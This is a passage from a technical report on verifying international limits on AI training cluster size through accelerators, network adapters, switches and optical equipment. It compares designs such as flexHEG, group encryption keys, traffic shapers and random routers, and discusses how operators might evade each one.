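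Suppose accelerator A sends a gradient to B, which is on A's list. A can verify from the signature that B has an approved key, but not whether B forwards the gradient to a third accelerator outside the set. If B works as designed, its own cap prevents this. If the prover has tampered with B, A can't detect the forwarding.

O'Gara and colleagues therefore warn that a few compromised devices could carry combined gradients between pods. In the data centre with 2,048 accelerators in 16 pods, a prover might need to compromise only 16 accelerators, one per pod, even though the limit is built into all of them. A pod needs 480 Mb/s with the Covenant-72B method, and each compromised accelerator's 400 Gb/s adapter could carry more than 800 times that.

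Switches cause a related problem even when nobody cheats. In larger scale-up networks, accelerators connect through switches. A switch that only forwards encrypted data doesn't need to be trusted, because it can't read the data. Some switches also add gradients together to reduce traffic, but they have to decrypt the gradients first. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such a switch would need its own secure hardware and would have to join the scheme as a member. Otherwise, the operator would have to give up combining gradients in the switches.

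An accelerator also has little information about the purpose of slow traffic leaving the set. An encrypted file could contain answers for users or a compressed update for a model in another pod. Unless the accelerator can also check the computation that produced the file, the limit depends on the cap being low enough. The accelerator can refuse fast links to older accelerators without the feature, but it can't stop them from forming their own cluster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves it to an international body to decide which of those clusters need oversight or a ban.

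### A secure processor beside the accelerator

In a plain fixed set, the accelerator enforces the limit on itself, so a verifier would have to trust a complex chip whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. Petrie and colleagues propose that a second, simpler chip enforce the limit instead, in a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). This secure processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. Its design would be public so that rival states could compare samples of the finished chip with the published plans.

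In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a part called the interlock. The secure processor has access to this data and controls the encryption keys, so it can withhold a key to keep an outsider from using the data, or block the traffic altogether. The accelerator can remain a black box because the secure processor doesn't depend on it to report its traffic accurately.

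Before a group of accelerators starts work, the operator declares which of them will send data to which. Each accelerator's secure processor identifies its partners from this declaration and requests permission from an outside authority to communicate with them. The authority replies with a signed certificate and the partners' public keys, and can add a bandwidth or time limit. Each secure processor then creates a key for its outgoing data, encrypts the key, and sends it to the approved partners. The partners can check the permission again before they accept the key. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version without the authority, in which each processor looks up the public keys in a local table. In that version, a limit on cluster size would have to come from the rules stored in the processors.

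The interlock has to keep up with the accelerator's traffic. For an H100, encrypting all NVLink traffic means processing 900 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte, or 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, which is about 3 per cent of the 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations an H100 can perform per second. Encrypting only the PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 per cent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could do the work instead of the accelerator. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would normally consider an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable, or 5 per cent if regulations require it. If full encryption is too expensive, the processors could check randomly chosen pieces of traffic, but according to the 2024 report, this would be more complex and easier to attack in unexpected ways.

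FlexHEG could enforce many rules besides cluster size, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model. Petrie and colleagues treat the cluster-size limit as the minimum rule. Small clusters could be exempt from all other checks, so their users would not have to describe their work in a form the secure processor can analyse. Owners who rejected later updates could also have a permanent right to return to this basic rule, which would protect them from governments that kept adding restrictions. Updates would need signatures from several parties.

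The rule caps traffic outside the cluster, averaged over several days so that operators can load a model quickly. Averaging isn't enough under a very low cap. Loading Llama 3.1 405B even once every three days would take about 25 times the average bandwidth that a 1 Mb/s cap allows. Petrie and colleagues also suggest exempting data that only the same cluster can decrypt, so that the operator could make fast backups but couldn't load them into another cluster. Another exemption could cover work that a regulator has approved and signed, such as serving a model known to be safe.

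A separate chip also creates a new weakness, because someone could divert accelerators from the factory before the secure processors are attached and use them without any limit. Petrie and colleagues note that the manufacturer could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator works only with its own secure processor. Pairing them requires the manufacturer's help and a change to the accelerator, both of which a separate chip would otherwise largely avoid.

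### How long it would take

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip governance mechanisms in general secure enough. Most of the difficulty lies in protecting them against physical tampering. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues aimed to manufacture flexHEG at scale within two to four years. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade.

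Their own estimate for building the limit into the accelerator is much longer, at 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work. They expect manufacturers to need one to four years to change all the leading designs. After the new accelerators go on sale, the older ones would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it did before 2025. Slower growth would keep older accelerators relevant for longer.

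Some of the parts already exist. The H100 can prove its identity, checks that its firmware comes from Nvidia, and has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would protect data on NVLink as well. These features keep customers' data confidential but don't limit how many accelerators can work together. An early flexHEG prototype measures the accelerator's power use, which could help identify the type of work, but the prototype doesn't control the accelerator's links.

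In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gave network limits inside the chip its lowest rating, "speculative", which it uses for concepts without a clear path to a working product. It rated limits in outside infrastructure "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. The "speculative" rating fits the complete system, since nobody has yet shown an accelerator that gives approved partners full speed and caps everyone else at a low speed. It seems harsh for the cryptography, much of which is already in commercial chips.

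Manufacturers could add the limit by changing only the firmware of existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider this faster than developing new hardware but less secure, because it relies on protections that weren't designed to stop a skilled attacker with physical access. It would still need the manufacturer's cooperation, since the accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

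## How would a limit built into the network adapter work?

In most AI servers the network adapter is a separate card, so an operator could install a restricted one without replacing the accelerators. Current adapters can limit their sending speed, block destinations and encrypt traffic. Some also have their own processor, which lets them apply rules that software on the server can't change. But in today's products the data centre's owner sets those rules, so an agreement would have to give the verifier some control over them.

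### The adapter's place in the server

Adapters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to move data directly between the memories of accelerators in different servers. The two servers first set which areas of memory they will open to each other, and after that neither server's main processor handles the data. Shah (2026) reports in *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* that Broadcom's Thor Ultra adapter sends data this way at 781 of a possible 800 Gb/s.

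RDMA traffic bypasses the server's operating system, so an ordinary software firewall there can't slow it. The adapter can, because every byte passes through it. It is also the last device that can firmly tie traffic to one server, because it plugs into that server's circuit board. A leaf switch can identify a packet's source only by the port it arrived on and the address the sender wrote on it, but technicians can move cables and software can write false addresses. Beyond the leaf switch, packets from many servers share the same fibres.

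A server usually has several adapters, and the limit has to cover all of them. Signal65's *Dell AMD Instinct Series GPU Cluster with Dell Networking* (2025) describes a server with eight accelerators and ten 400 Gb/s Broadcom cards. One unrestricted card would leave the server with a 400 Gb/s connection, hundreds of times the highest cap proposed for a whole pod.

### Limiting the rate

Network engineers commonly limit rates with a token bucket. Each token is permission to send one byte and is unrelated to the tokens of a language model. The adapter adds tokens to the bucket at a fixed rate until the bucket is full, and removes one for every byte it sends. When the bucket is empty, the adapter delays packets or drops them.

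For example, a pod might have a cap of 5 Mb/s (625 KB/s) and a bucket that holds one minute's worth of tokens (37.5 MB). After an idle minute, the pod could send 30 MB of images at full speed, and the bucket would refill in 48 seconds. The first 37.5 MB of a compressed 11 GB update from the Covenant-72B method would leave immediately, but the rest would take almost five hours. An uncompressed gradient for Llama 3.1 405B would take 15 days.

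A larger bucket allows larger bursts but doesn't change the long-run average. In this example, the pod could send 75 MB in one minute, twice the cap, by using a full bucket and the tokens that arrive while it empties. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s, averaged over 60 seconds, corresponds to a bucket of 7.5 GB. About two-thirds of the 11 GB update would leave at once, and the rest would follow within half a minute.

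Thor Ultra can limit the rate of a single connection, a port, or a virtual adapter assigned to one customer. None of these quite suits a pod. The card supports more than 64,000 connections, so a limit of 5 Mb/s on each would still allow 320 Gb/s in total. A limit on the port would also slow the permitted traffic inside the pod. The adapter needs a single limit on the combined traffic leaving the pod and no limit on traffic inside it. Thor Ultra's flow meters, which drop packets above a set rate, come closest to this.

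If 128 adapters split a 5 Mb/s cap equally, each could send only about 5 KB/s. Operators could avoid this by building on the way many data centres already separate their traffic. According to Nvidia, cloud companies manage north-south traffic with DPUs, which are adapters with their own processors and software, while other adapters carry the east-west traffic among accelerators. The east-west adapters could block all traffic between the pod and the outside, while the DPUs carry prompts and answers. With eight accelerators and one DPU per server, operators would manage 16 buckets for the pod instead of 128.

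### Limiting the destinations

The adapter can tell the two kinds of traffic apart by comparing each packet's destination with a list of the pod's members. Cloud companies use similar rules to keep customers separate. According to TechIntelPro's *Netris extends AI network automation to NVIDIA BlueField DPUs*, the networking company Netris uses Nvidia's DPUs to separate customers who rent single accelerators in the same server. A cluster-size limit would apply the same kind of separation to accelerators that belong to one owner.

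An address list is weak evidence on its own, because the owner assigns the addresses. If a member of the pod is switched off, the owner could give its address to a server elsewhere in the building. Encryption can keep that server from communicating with the pod, because the server wouldn't have the pod's key.

### Counting chips with group keys

O'Gara and colleagues' idea of limiting a cluster through its encryption keys suits adapters well. A key issuer, acting for the verifier, could run the scheme like this:

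1. Each adapter proves its identity with a secret key from the factory, and signs a statement of which firmware it runs.
2. The issuer checks that the adapter doesn't already belong to another pod, then creates one random group key for the new pod.
3. It encrypts a separate copy of the group key for each member, so that only that adapter can open it.
4. The adapters use the group key for all fast traffic and discard fast traffic that they can't decrypt. Everything else has to pass through the token bucket.
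5. The key expires after a set time, and the issuer sends a new one to the current members.

If the issuer makes 128 copies of a group key, only 128 adapters can exchange data with one another at full speed. The data centre with 2,048 accelerators would need 16 group keys and 2,048 copies in total. When an adapter fails, the issuer creates a new key for the remaining 127 and the replacement. The new key also shuts out any working adapter that the owner reported as broken.

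This limits the number of adapters, which equals the number of accelerators only if each accelerator has one adapter. If eight accelerators shared each adapter, 128 copies would admit 1,024 accelerators. Each accelerator would have only an eighth of a 400 Gb/s port, but 50 Gb/s is enough for low-communication training. Conversely, one accelerator may use several adapters. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a new rack, Helios, with up to 2.4 Tb/s per accelerator, as much as three 800 Gb/s adapters provide. With three adapters per accelerator, 128 copies would cover only 42 accelerators. The issuer therefore has to know how many accelerators use each adapter, and inspectors have to confirm that nobody adds more, either directly or over scale-up links that don't pass through the adapter.

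If the owner extracts a shared key from one card, any number of outside machines can use it until it expires. The issuer could instead create a different key for each pair of adapters. A pod of 128 adapters would need 8,128 keys, with 127 in each adapter, but anyone who extracted the keys from one card could impersonate only that card.

The encryption hardware already exists. Thor Ultra and BlueField-4, Nvidia's newest DPU, both support PSP, a protocol for encrypting traffic in data centres, and can attest to their identity. Their documentation doesn't describe an outside issuer that counts the members of a group, so an agreement would have to add one.

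### Signed traffic counters

An adapter can also report traffic without restricting it. It would keep a running total of the bytes sent out of the pod, and regularly sign that total along with the time and its own serial number. The verifier would subtract each reading from the next to see how much the pod had sent. Under a 5 Mb/s cap, the total may rise by at most 2.25 GB an hour. A running total includes bursts between readings, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rate alarm could miss.

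Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that any such report has to establish that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. A signature from the adapter helps show that the readings are unaltered, but it does little to show that every link is covered, because an adapter has no information about a card that the owner never declared.

BlueField can already export far more detail than a cap requires. According to a presentation summary from Tech Field Day, it sends a record of every packet, without the contents, to a collector that the operator runs. Under a treaty, the verifier would need to receive signed totals directly or have a way to check that the operator had passed them on unchanged.

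Keeping a fingerprint of the contents is much harder than counting bytes. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the British hardware company Amodo tried to compute such fingerprints on a BlueField-3 card. The card handles 400 Gb/s of traffic, but its encryption hardware could fingerprint only about 162 Gb/s, because every packet had to cross the card's memory twice. Software on its 16 processor cores didn't reach 400 Gb/s either.

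### Keeping the server out of the settings

An ordinary adapter takes its settings from the server's operating system. Broadcom's tools for managing its Thor Ultra adapter, for example, run on Linux. Anyone who controls the server's operating system could therefore raise the limit, unless the adapter's firmware blocked the change. A DPU can avoid this problem because it runs its own operating system on its own processor.

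Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), an installation guide for the BlueField-3 DPU, treats the server as untrusted. The DPU appears to the server as a standard network adapter, but its controls are on a separate management network that the server can't reach. All the server's traffic to the high-speed network passes through the DPU, so a customer can have full control of a rented server without being able to change the network rules.

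Until recently, this protection mostly covered north-south traffic. Gradients used other adapters, which the server configured. In Nvidia's Astra design, announced in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU) connects directly to each adapter that serves the accelerators, and only the DPU can configure those adapters. The operator sends rules to the DPU through a separate port, and the adapters enforce them in hardware. Nvidia says this is the first time a DPU has controlled all network traffic to and from a server. This makes Astra the closest commercial product to an adapter-based cluster limit.

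AMD divides the work differently, with its Salina DPU handling front-end traffic and its Vulcano adapters carrying data between racks. AMD doesn't describe Salina as controlling the Vulcano cards, so a limit on gradient traffic would probably have to run on the Vulcano cards. AMD says that software updates can add new functions to its adapters, which would make such a limit easier to install later.

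All these protections work against the customer who rents the server. The company that owns the data centre keeps control of the adapters, and in Nvidia's guide the owner's administrators choose the root password for every DPU. These protections would be enough if a regulator trusted a cloud company to restrict its customers. Under a treaty, however, the owner is usually the prover, the party that has to show it is complying with the limit.

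| Function | In current products | What a treaty would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Limits per connection, virtual adapter or port | One cap for the pod, which the owner can't raise |
| Permitted destinations | Lists that separate customers | A list signed by the verifier |
| Encryption | Fast encryption and device identities | An outside issuer that limits the number of keys |
| Traffic counters | Detailed records for the operator | Totals signed for the verifier |
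| Isolation | Protection from the server's user | Protection from the data centre's owner |

### Giving the verifier control

The last row is the hardest to add. A manufacturer could put the verifier's public key in the adapter's firmware, so that the adapter accepts a new cap or list only with the verifier's signature. The owner could still control everything else, such as restarting the card or choosing a route within the pod. Requiring the owner's signature as well would prevent the verifier from tightening the cap alone, but it would also let the owner block a change that better training methods had made necessary.

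Firmware updates need the same protection, because a new version could remove the limit. BlueField-4 and Thor Ultra accept only authenticated firmware, but the manufacturer still controls what they run. The verifier would have to approve each version and use attestation to check which one is installed.

Two rival states may not agree on who should make the traffic-limiting device. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own and install the two in series. Data then has to pass through both, so the lower cap applies and neither side can raise it alone. The proposal is for equipment at the edge of a pod. Putting a second card behind every adapter would take far more devices.

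### Prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that used DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays, the thin units that slide into a rack. They call the work a success and say that it supports the case for network limits, but they give no speeds, number of trays or results of attempts to defeat it. Amodo's own overview, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, mentions packet fingerprinting, network taps, power analysis and memory wipes, but not the limiter. The prototype is therefore evidence that a DPU can cap a tray's bandwidth, which current documentation already suggested, but it provides little evidence about whether the cap would hold if the owner tried to defeat it.

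Lucid Computing plans a more demanding test, which it describes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A programmable adapter called FlexNIC and a traffic limiter would restrict the connections of two servers with eight H100s each, and would record measurements of the traffic without keeping its contents. A government-funded research institute would then attack the system, including through hidden network routes, without first showing the company its test plan. The institute and the company have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

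The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid Computing says the result won't be secure enough for a treaty, and that the hardest part of scaling up is the number of devices in the traffic's path and confirming that each is properly installed. Few people are working on these problems. In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the AI verification field had about 15 full-time engineers. The author runs Amodo and is asking for more public funding, but the estimate fits with how little anyone has tested.

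### Accelerators with their own ports, and cloud companies' own cards

Some accelerators don't need a separate adapter. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 Ethernet ports on the chip, and Google's TPUs have built-in links that join thousands of them into one system. A restricted adapter would not limit these connections. The limit would have to be built into the accelerator, which would require a long redesign, or into the equipment its ports connect to.

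A limit in separate adapters would also become less effective as scale-up networks grow. AMD's Helios rack connects 72 accelerators without using its Vulcano network adapters, so a limit in those adapters can't divide the rack into smaller pods. GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* reports on a Delos Data design that would extend scale-up links by cable to thousands of accelerators. If such designs become common, an adapter limit could leave very large clusters intact.

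A signed report from a network card is harder to trust when the cloud company being checked also designed the card. Amazon's Nitro cards, for example, keep customers away from the network settings much as BlueField does, but Amazon designs them and controls their firmware. If Amazon were the prover, a verifier accepting a Nitro card's signed report would be relying on Amazon's own assurance. The verifier would have to inspect the card's design and compare sample cards with it, or place another device behind the card. If a company buys its DPUs, as Microsoft does from AMD for at least one service, the supplier could hold the signing keys instead.

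## How would a limit built into the switch work?

The data centre with 2,048 accelerators has 96 switches, so a verifier would have far fewer switches than adapters to check. But no single switch determines a cluster's size, because operators can join several switches. A switch-based limit therefore needs either a map of the whole network or a restricted connection at the edge of each pod. Scher and Thiergart have designed a restricted connection, as has Lucid Computing, but neither design has been built.

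### Why limiting ports doesn't limit clusters

A government might try to prevent large clusters by banning switches with many ports. Suppose every switch has k ports. In a two-tier network where all accelerators can send at full speed, each leaf switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for the spine. Each spine switch can connect k leaf switches, so the network can join up to k × k/2 = k²/2 accelerators. For 64-port switches the maximum is 2,048, which is the size of the example data centre.

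Operators who want to connect more accelerators can add a third tier. They build blocks of k/2 leaf switches and k/2 middle switches, then join k blocks with top-tier switches. Each block serves (k/2)² accelerators, so the total is k × (k/2)² = k³/4, or 65,536 accelerators with the same 64-port switches. Every further tier multiplies the total by k/2. Even if a treaty banned all switches with more than eight ports, an operator could still connect 2,048 accelerators in five tiers. This would take 2,304 switches instead of the 96 needed with 64-port switches, so the ban would make the cluster more expensive and slower but wouldn't prevent it.

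The largest switch chips on sale in 2026 have many more than 64 ports. Broadcom (2026) has shipped its Tomahawk 6 in volume since March, with 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s or 1,024 lanes of 100 Gb/s. Marvell's rival chip also has 512 lanes and was about to reach its first test customers in July, according to Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*. For InfiniBand, Nvidia sells a switch with 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. If each Tomahawk lane serves as one port, the formulas give these maximum sizes:

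| Switch | Ports | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in the example data centre | 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| Nvidia Quantum-X800 | 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |
| Tomahawk 6 at 200 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | about 34 million |
| Tomahawk 6 at 100 Gb/s | 1,024 | 524,288 | about 268 million |

Ports are also hard to count consistently. Tomahawk 6 has twice as many ports when each runs at half the speed, 100 Gb/s, which is still about 200 times what a whole pod needs for the Covenant-72B method. Nvidia's SN6800 has 2,048 ports of 200 Gb/s in one box, but the box contains four chips. The ports use all the chips' capacity, leaving none for links between the chips, so the box works more like four 512-port switches.

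Some operators also build several networks side by side. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line at Broadcom, told Gazettabyte that eight parallel networks could each add 200 Gb/s to an accelerator's connection, which avoids a third tier of switches. A bandwidth cap would then have to cover all eight. If the verifier overlooked one, a pod of 128 accelerators would keep 25.6 Tb/s of unrestricted bandwidth.

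### Building a map from switch reports

A leaf switch in the example data centre has 32 accelerators below it and 32 fibres above it. It would have the same numbers in a separate network of 128 accelerators or in a three-tier network of 65,536. The size of the cluster depends on how all the switches are wired together, and a single switch has information only about its own ports.

Software can combine information from many switches. Cisco (2025), for example, uses its Nexus Dashboard to display the wiring of a 256-accelerator cluster in its own data centre. That map is for the operator. A verifier would need reports that the operator can't alter, which a hypothetical scheme could provide as follows:

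1. Each switch sends a new random number over every cable. The device at the other end signs the number and its own port number with a secret key from the factory.
2. The switch lists the device and port at the other end of each cable, marks its empty ports, and signs the list with the time.
3. The verifier matches the two ends of every cable and investigates any cable that only one end reports.
4. Starting from one accelerator, the verifier follows every fast link to the next device, and continues until there are no new devices to add. The accelerators found this way could all work together.
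5. The verifier repeats the search from any accelerator not yet counted.

The 96 switches in the example have 6,144 ports. Of these, 2,048 connect to adapters and 4,096 connect to the two ends of the leaf-to-spine fibres. In the original layout, the search would reach all 2,048 accelerators. If the operator had moved the fibres to give each pod its own two spine switches, the search would find 16 separate groups of 128 accelerators.

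If a switch fails to report, its neighbours still report their cables to it. If the silent switch is a spine switch in the original layout, 64 leaf switches each report one fibre to it, which accounts for all its ports. If it is a leaf switch, the spine switches' reports account for 32 ports, and the adapters can account for the other 32 if they also send signed reports. Without the adapters' reports, those 32 ports are unexplained and could carry 12.8 Tb/s to another pod.

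The safe assumption is that unexplained ports are connected to each other. If one leaf switch in each of two pods stopped reporting, the verifier would count the pods as one cluster of 256 until somebody inspected them. Switches fail, so the rules would need to allow time for repairs.

A complete set of reports can't reveal a hidden switch connected only to hidden adapters, so inspectors would have to look for such equipment. The operator could also move a cable after one report and return it before the next. Even a brief change matters, because one 400 Gb/s fibre carries 80,000 times as much as a 5 Mb/s cap allows. Each report could include a running count of how often each port has lost its connection, to expose such changes.

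### The controls in today's switches

Switch settings can slow or block traffic between two pods even when a cable connects them. Port shaping limits how fast a port sends data, using the same token-bucket method as an adapter. But a pod has 128 uplinks, so dividing a 5 Mb/s cap equally would give each only about 39 kb/s.

Shaping also works poorly in the middle of a training network. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026) explains that a single dropped packet can stall an exchange among accelerators. To avoid drops, a congested switch signals the device sending it traffic to pause. If a shaped port fills up, these pauses can spread back into the pod and delay permitted traffic. It is simpler to block traffic between pods on the fast network and shape only the ordinary Ethernet connection that carries prompts and answers.

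Cloud companies already block traffic this way to separate their customers, called tenants. On Ethernet, each tenant has a separate routing table and a network number that labels its packets. The operator assigns switch ports to the tenant, and accelerators on those ports can't reach other tenants unless the operator creates a route.

InfiniBand uses partition keys to specify which adapters may communicate. Despite the name, they are short labels and don't encrypt anything. A central program called the subnet manager finds every device on the network, assigns addresses and configures where each switch forwards packets. It therefore already has the kind of map a verifier would want, although the program belongs to the operator.

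NVLink partitions divide the accelerators in a rack such as the NVL72 into groups. Unlike a limit in the network adapters, they could enforce a pod size smaller than a rack.

Switches also measure traffic. Nvidia describes a test on its Israel-1 supercomputer in which an AI job kept losing bandwidth. Adapter readings showed that the adapters were resending packets, and switch readings showed that the errors came from one port on a spine switch. In a healthy network of this type, traffic spreads evenly over the links between leaf and spine switches, so uneven traffic suggests that some leaf switches have different settings. A verifier could use such readings to check whether the reported wiring fits the traffic.

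The operator commands all of these controls today, through several separate programs:

| Control | What it does | Operator's software |
|---|---|---|
| Port shaping | Limits a port's sending rate | The switch's operating system or an Ethernet controller |
| Ethernet isolation | Separates groups of switch ports | An Ethernet controller, such as Netris |
| InfiniBand partitions | Separate groups of adapters | Nvidia's Unified Fabric Manager |
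| NVLink partitions | Separate groups of accelerators | Nvidia's NMX Controller |
| Telemetry | Streams measurements | A collector, such as Nvidia's NetQ |

Netris can coordinate the three kinds of isolation. The operator lists a tenant's servers, and the software works out the matching switch ports, adapters and accelerators. A cluster-size limit could treat each pod as a tenant with at most 128 accelerators. But Netris advertises that operators can resize a tenant in minutes, so they could also easily remove the limit. The verifier would need to approve every change in a tenant's membership, for example by signing it.

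Netris also warns that the networks may apply a change at different speeds, leaving short periods when tenants aren't fully separated. Even a very short gap would matter for a cluster-size limit, because a pod at full speed could send the 11 GB update from the Covenant-72B method in about two milliseconds.

### A connection with two speeds

Scher and Thiergart would give each pod special networking equipment with a slow mode of 1 Mb/s and a fast mode of 400 Gb/s. A physical selector changes the mode. Inspectors and cameras can check the selector's position, so the verifier doesn't need access to the model, its training data or its code.

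The operator would serve users in slow mode and change to fast mode about every 48 hours to load a model. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of these fast periods to future work, but their length would need close control because the device can carry 3 TB in one extra minute of fast mode, about as much as in nine months of slow mode. A device that returned to slow mode automatically after carrying a set amount of data would be safer than one that relied on a technician and a camera.

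The verifier would also have to check that the pod has no other connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest random inspections, and supervision of the supply chain so that nobody replaces the approved slow cables with faster ones. They estimate that a pod could join a training run at around 500 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone connection, so they suggest that each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

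According to a 2024 estimate, the equipment would take less than two years to develop and cost little, because manufacturers could adapt existing technology. Until it was ready, plugging and unplugging a cable would achieve the same thing. Running the system would mean paying for inspectors and physical security, and some pods might have to stop generating images.

Operators would also lose flexibility. If demand for one model rose suddenly, they might have to wait up to two days to load it into another pod. They could avoid this by storing several models inside each pod, but the slow mode would still make other routine work difficult. For example, downloading a 1 GB software package at 1 Mb/s takes more than two hours.

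### Traffic shapers and a random router

Lucid Computing would place a traffic shaper at each pod's uplink, its connection to the outside-facing network. The shaper measures and delays traffic but doesn't need to read it. The pods don't need a fast mode at 1 Gb/s per 72-accelerator rack.

Pods can't contact each other directly. They accept requests only from the router, which picks a pod at random for each request, and the pod's answer goes back to the outside program that sent it. An operator could easily collect gradients or intermediate results from the pods, but couldn't choose which pod receives them next. The verifier and the operator would develop the router together, using standard hardware or open designs, and the router wouldn't record requests.

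Random routing makes ordinary conversations require more computation. A pod normally keeps the intermediate results from earlier messages, so it has to process only the new text. If the next message goes to a different pod, that pod has to process the whole conversation again. If an AI agent makes 100 requests, each adding 1,000 tokens, a single pod that keeps its results would process 100,000 tokens. If every request went to a new pod, the pods would process about five million in total. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research.

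A busy pod might also need to stop receiving new requests briefly. Lucid Computing suggests letting it leave the router's list for about ten seconds and limiting how many pods can do so at once. Without that limit, an operator could pause every pod except one and so choose where a message goes.

In a large data centre, the verifier would also decide which pods share a router and reshuffle them regularly, so that the operator can't group pods that hold the same part of a model. After a reshuffle, an operator training a model in secret would need about 30 to 70 hours to move each pod's training data back through the capped connection. Lucid Computing would limit storage in the pods too, because a pod with more storage can hold more of a model.

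Lucid Computing's design allows pods to do only inference, which means running finished models. The company considers this its most burdensome requirement. Many AI agents search the web or run code while they work. A model in a pod could only output a request for a search. A program outside the pod would do the search and send the results back through the router as a new request.

Text generation and classification would need few changes, but it would be much harder to debug software interactively, install packages when needed, read directly from a database or run experimental research code. The operator would also have to fine-tune models elsewhere, and the verifier would need another way to check the accelerators used for fine-tuning.

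### Both designs in the example data centre

With 16 pods of 128 accelerators, either design needs 16 boundary devices. The operator would first have to separate the pods' fast networks, because a limit on the outside-facing network is useless if gradients can still travel between pods through the spine switches.

Each pod has 16 servers with eight accelerators each. In Cisco's data centre, servers of this size have two extra ports for storage and two for the outside-facing network. If the example servers have the same ports, each pod has 64 extra connections, and all of them have to pass through its boundary device.

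| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | 16 two-speed devices | 16 shapers and one random router |
| Usual bandwidth for all pods combined | 16 Mb/s | About 28 Gb/s |
| Time to load Llama 3.1 405B into a pod | 16 seconds, about every 48 hours | About an hour, at any time |
| Main cost to the operator | Waiting to load models; limits on images | Rereading conversations; moving other work out of the pods |

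Lucid Computing's cap, scaled by the number of accelerators, comes to about 1.8 Gb/s per pod. Scher and Thiergart's cap would leave the entire data centre with less bandwidth than many home internet connections.

The random router would add little protection here, because there are only 16 pods and Lucid Computing's analysis assumes at least 100 behind each router. If a secret model filled four pods, the operator could train four copies on the 16 pods, and one message in four would reach a pod with the right layers. A model that fits in one pod wouldn't need its messages to reach particular pods. With 80 GB per accelerator and eight bytes per parameter, a pod could train a model with up to about 1.3 trillion parameters. Lucid Computing's estimate of a 350-fold slowdown doesn't apply here because it is for much larger fleets and models.

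### When pods share leaf switches

In the example so far, each pod has four leaf switches to itself. Many AI data centres use a different layout, called rail-optimised wiring, which spreads each server's ports over several leaf switches. Cisco connects 32 servers to eight leaf switches this way. The first port of every server goes to the first switch, the second port to the second switch, and so on. Accelerators in the same position in different servers can then exchange data through a single leaf switch.

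With this wiring, the example data centre would have eight blocks, each with 256 accelerators and eight leaf switches. A pod of 128 is half a block, so two pods would share every leaf switch in their block. The two pods could exchange up to 51.2 Tb/s without using the spine, so slowing the uplinks wouldn't affect this traffic. Cisco reports that its own jobs fit within a block, so the traffic between their accelerators doesn't reach the spine switches, and a limit or monitor placed there would miss these jobs.

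The operator could give each pod four of the eight leaf switches, but would have to move 1,024 accelerator cables, half of those in the data centre. Giving each pod its own two spine switches would mean moving another 1,920 fibres. The operator could instead leave the cables in place and use Ethernet isolation or partition keys to separate the two pods on each switch. This is much quicker, but inspectors could no longer confirm the limit by tracing cables. The rule could also set the pod size at 256 accelerators to match the blocks, but block sizes vary, and Cisco plans blocks of up to 512 with its next switches.

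Larger switches make the mismatch worse. With 512-port switches, the example data centre would need only eight leaf and four spine switches. Each leaf switch would serve 256 accelerators, so two pods would share it even without rail-optimised wiring.

A switch with exactly 128 ports would solve the problem for pods of 128. Cisco's next model can provide 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, enough to connect a whole pod without a spine. Sixteen of these switches could replace the original 96. Accelerators would fill every port, leaving none for a cable to another pod. The operator could still disconnect one accelerator and use its port to reach another pod at 400 Gb/s, but a signed report from the switch would show the change.

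## What can optical transceivers and network taps add?

Transceivers and taps work on the light in a fibre, so they can be used with any make of accelerator or switch. They are also much simpler than switches and adapters. A transceiver could limit a link's speed, while a network tap copies traffic so that a verifier can check it later. A third device, the optical circuit switch, could control which pods are physically connected.

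### What a transceiver contains and reports

A transceiver contains a laser, a modulator that varies the light to encode bits, and a detector for the incoming signal. A signal processor corrects distortion, and a small controller exchanges information with the switch or adapter that holds the transceiver. This information normally includes the manufacturer, serial number, supported speeds, temperature, and the strength of the light sent and received. Operators use it to find failing links.

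A transceiver is poorly suited to enforcing traffic rules because it converts a raw stream of bits without sorting them into packets. It can't read addresses, so it can't slow only the traffic bound for another pod. It also has little processing power to spare. *Programmable Compute-in-Transit using Integrated Photonics* (2026) describes an exception, a prototype plug-in module that does calculations on data passing through it. However, the prototype accepts only signals with two levels, while fast data-centre links use four.

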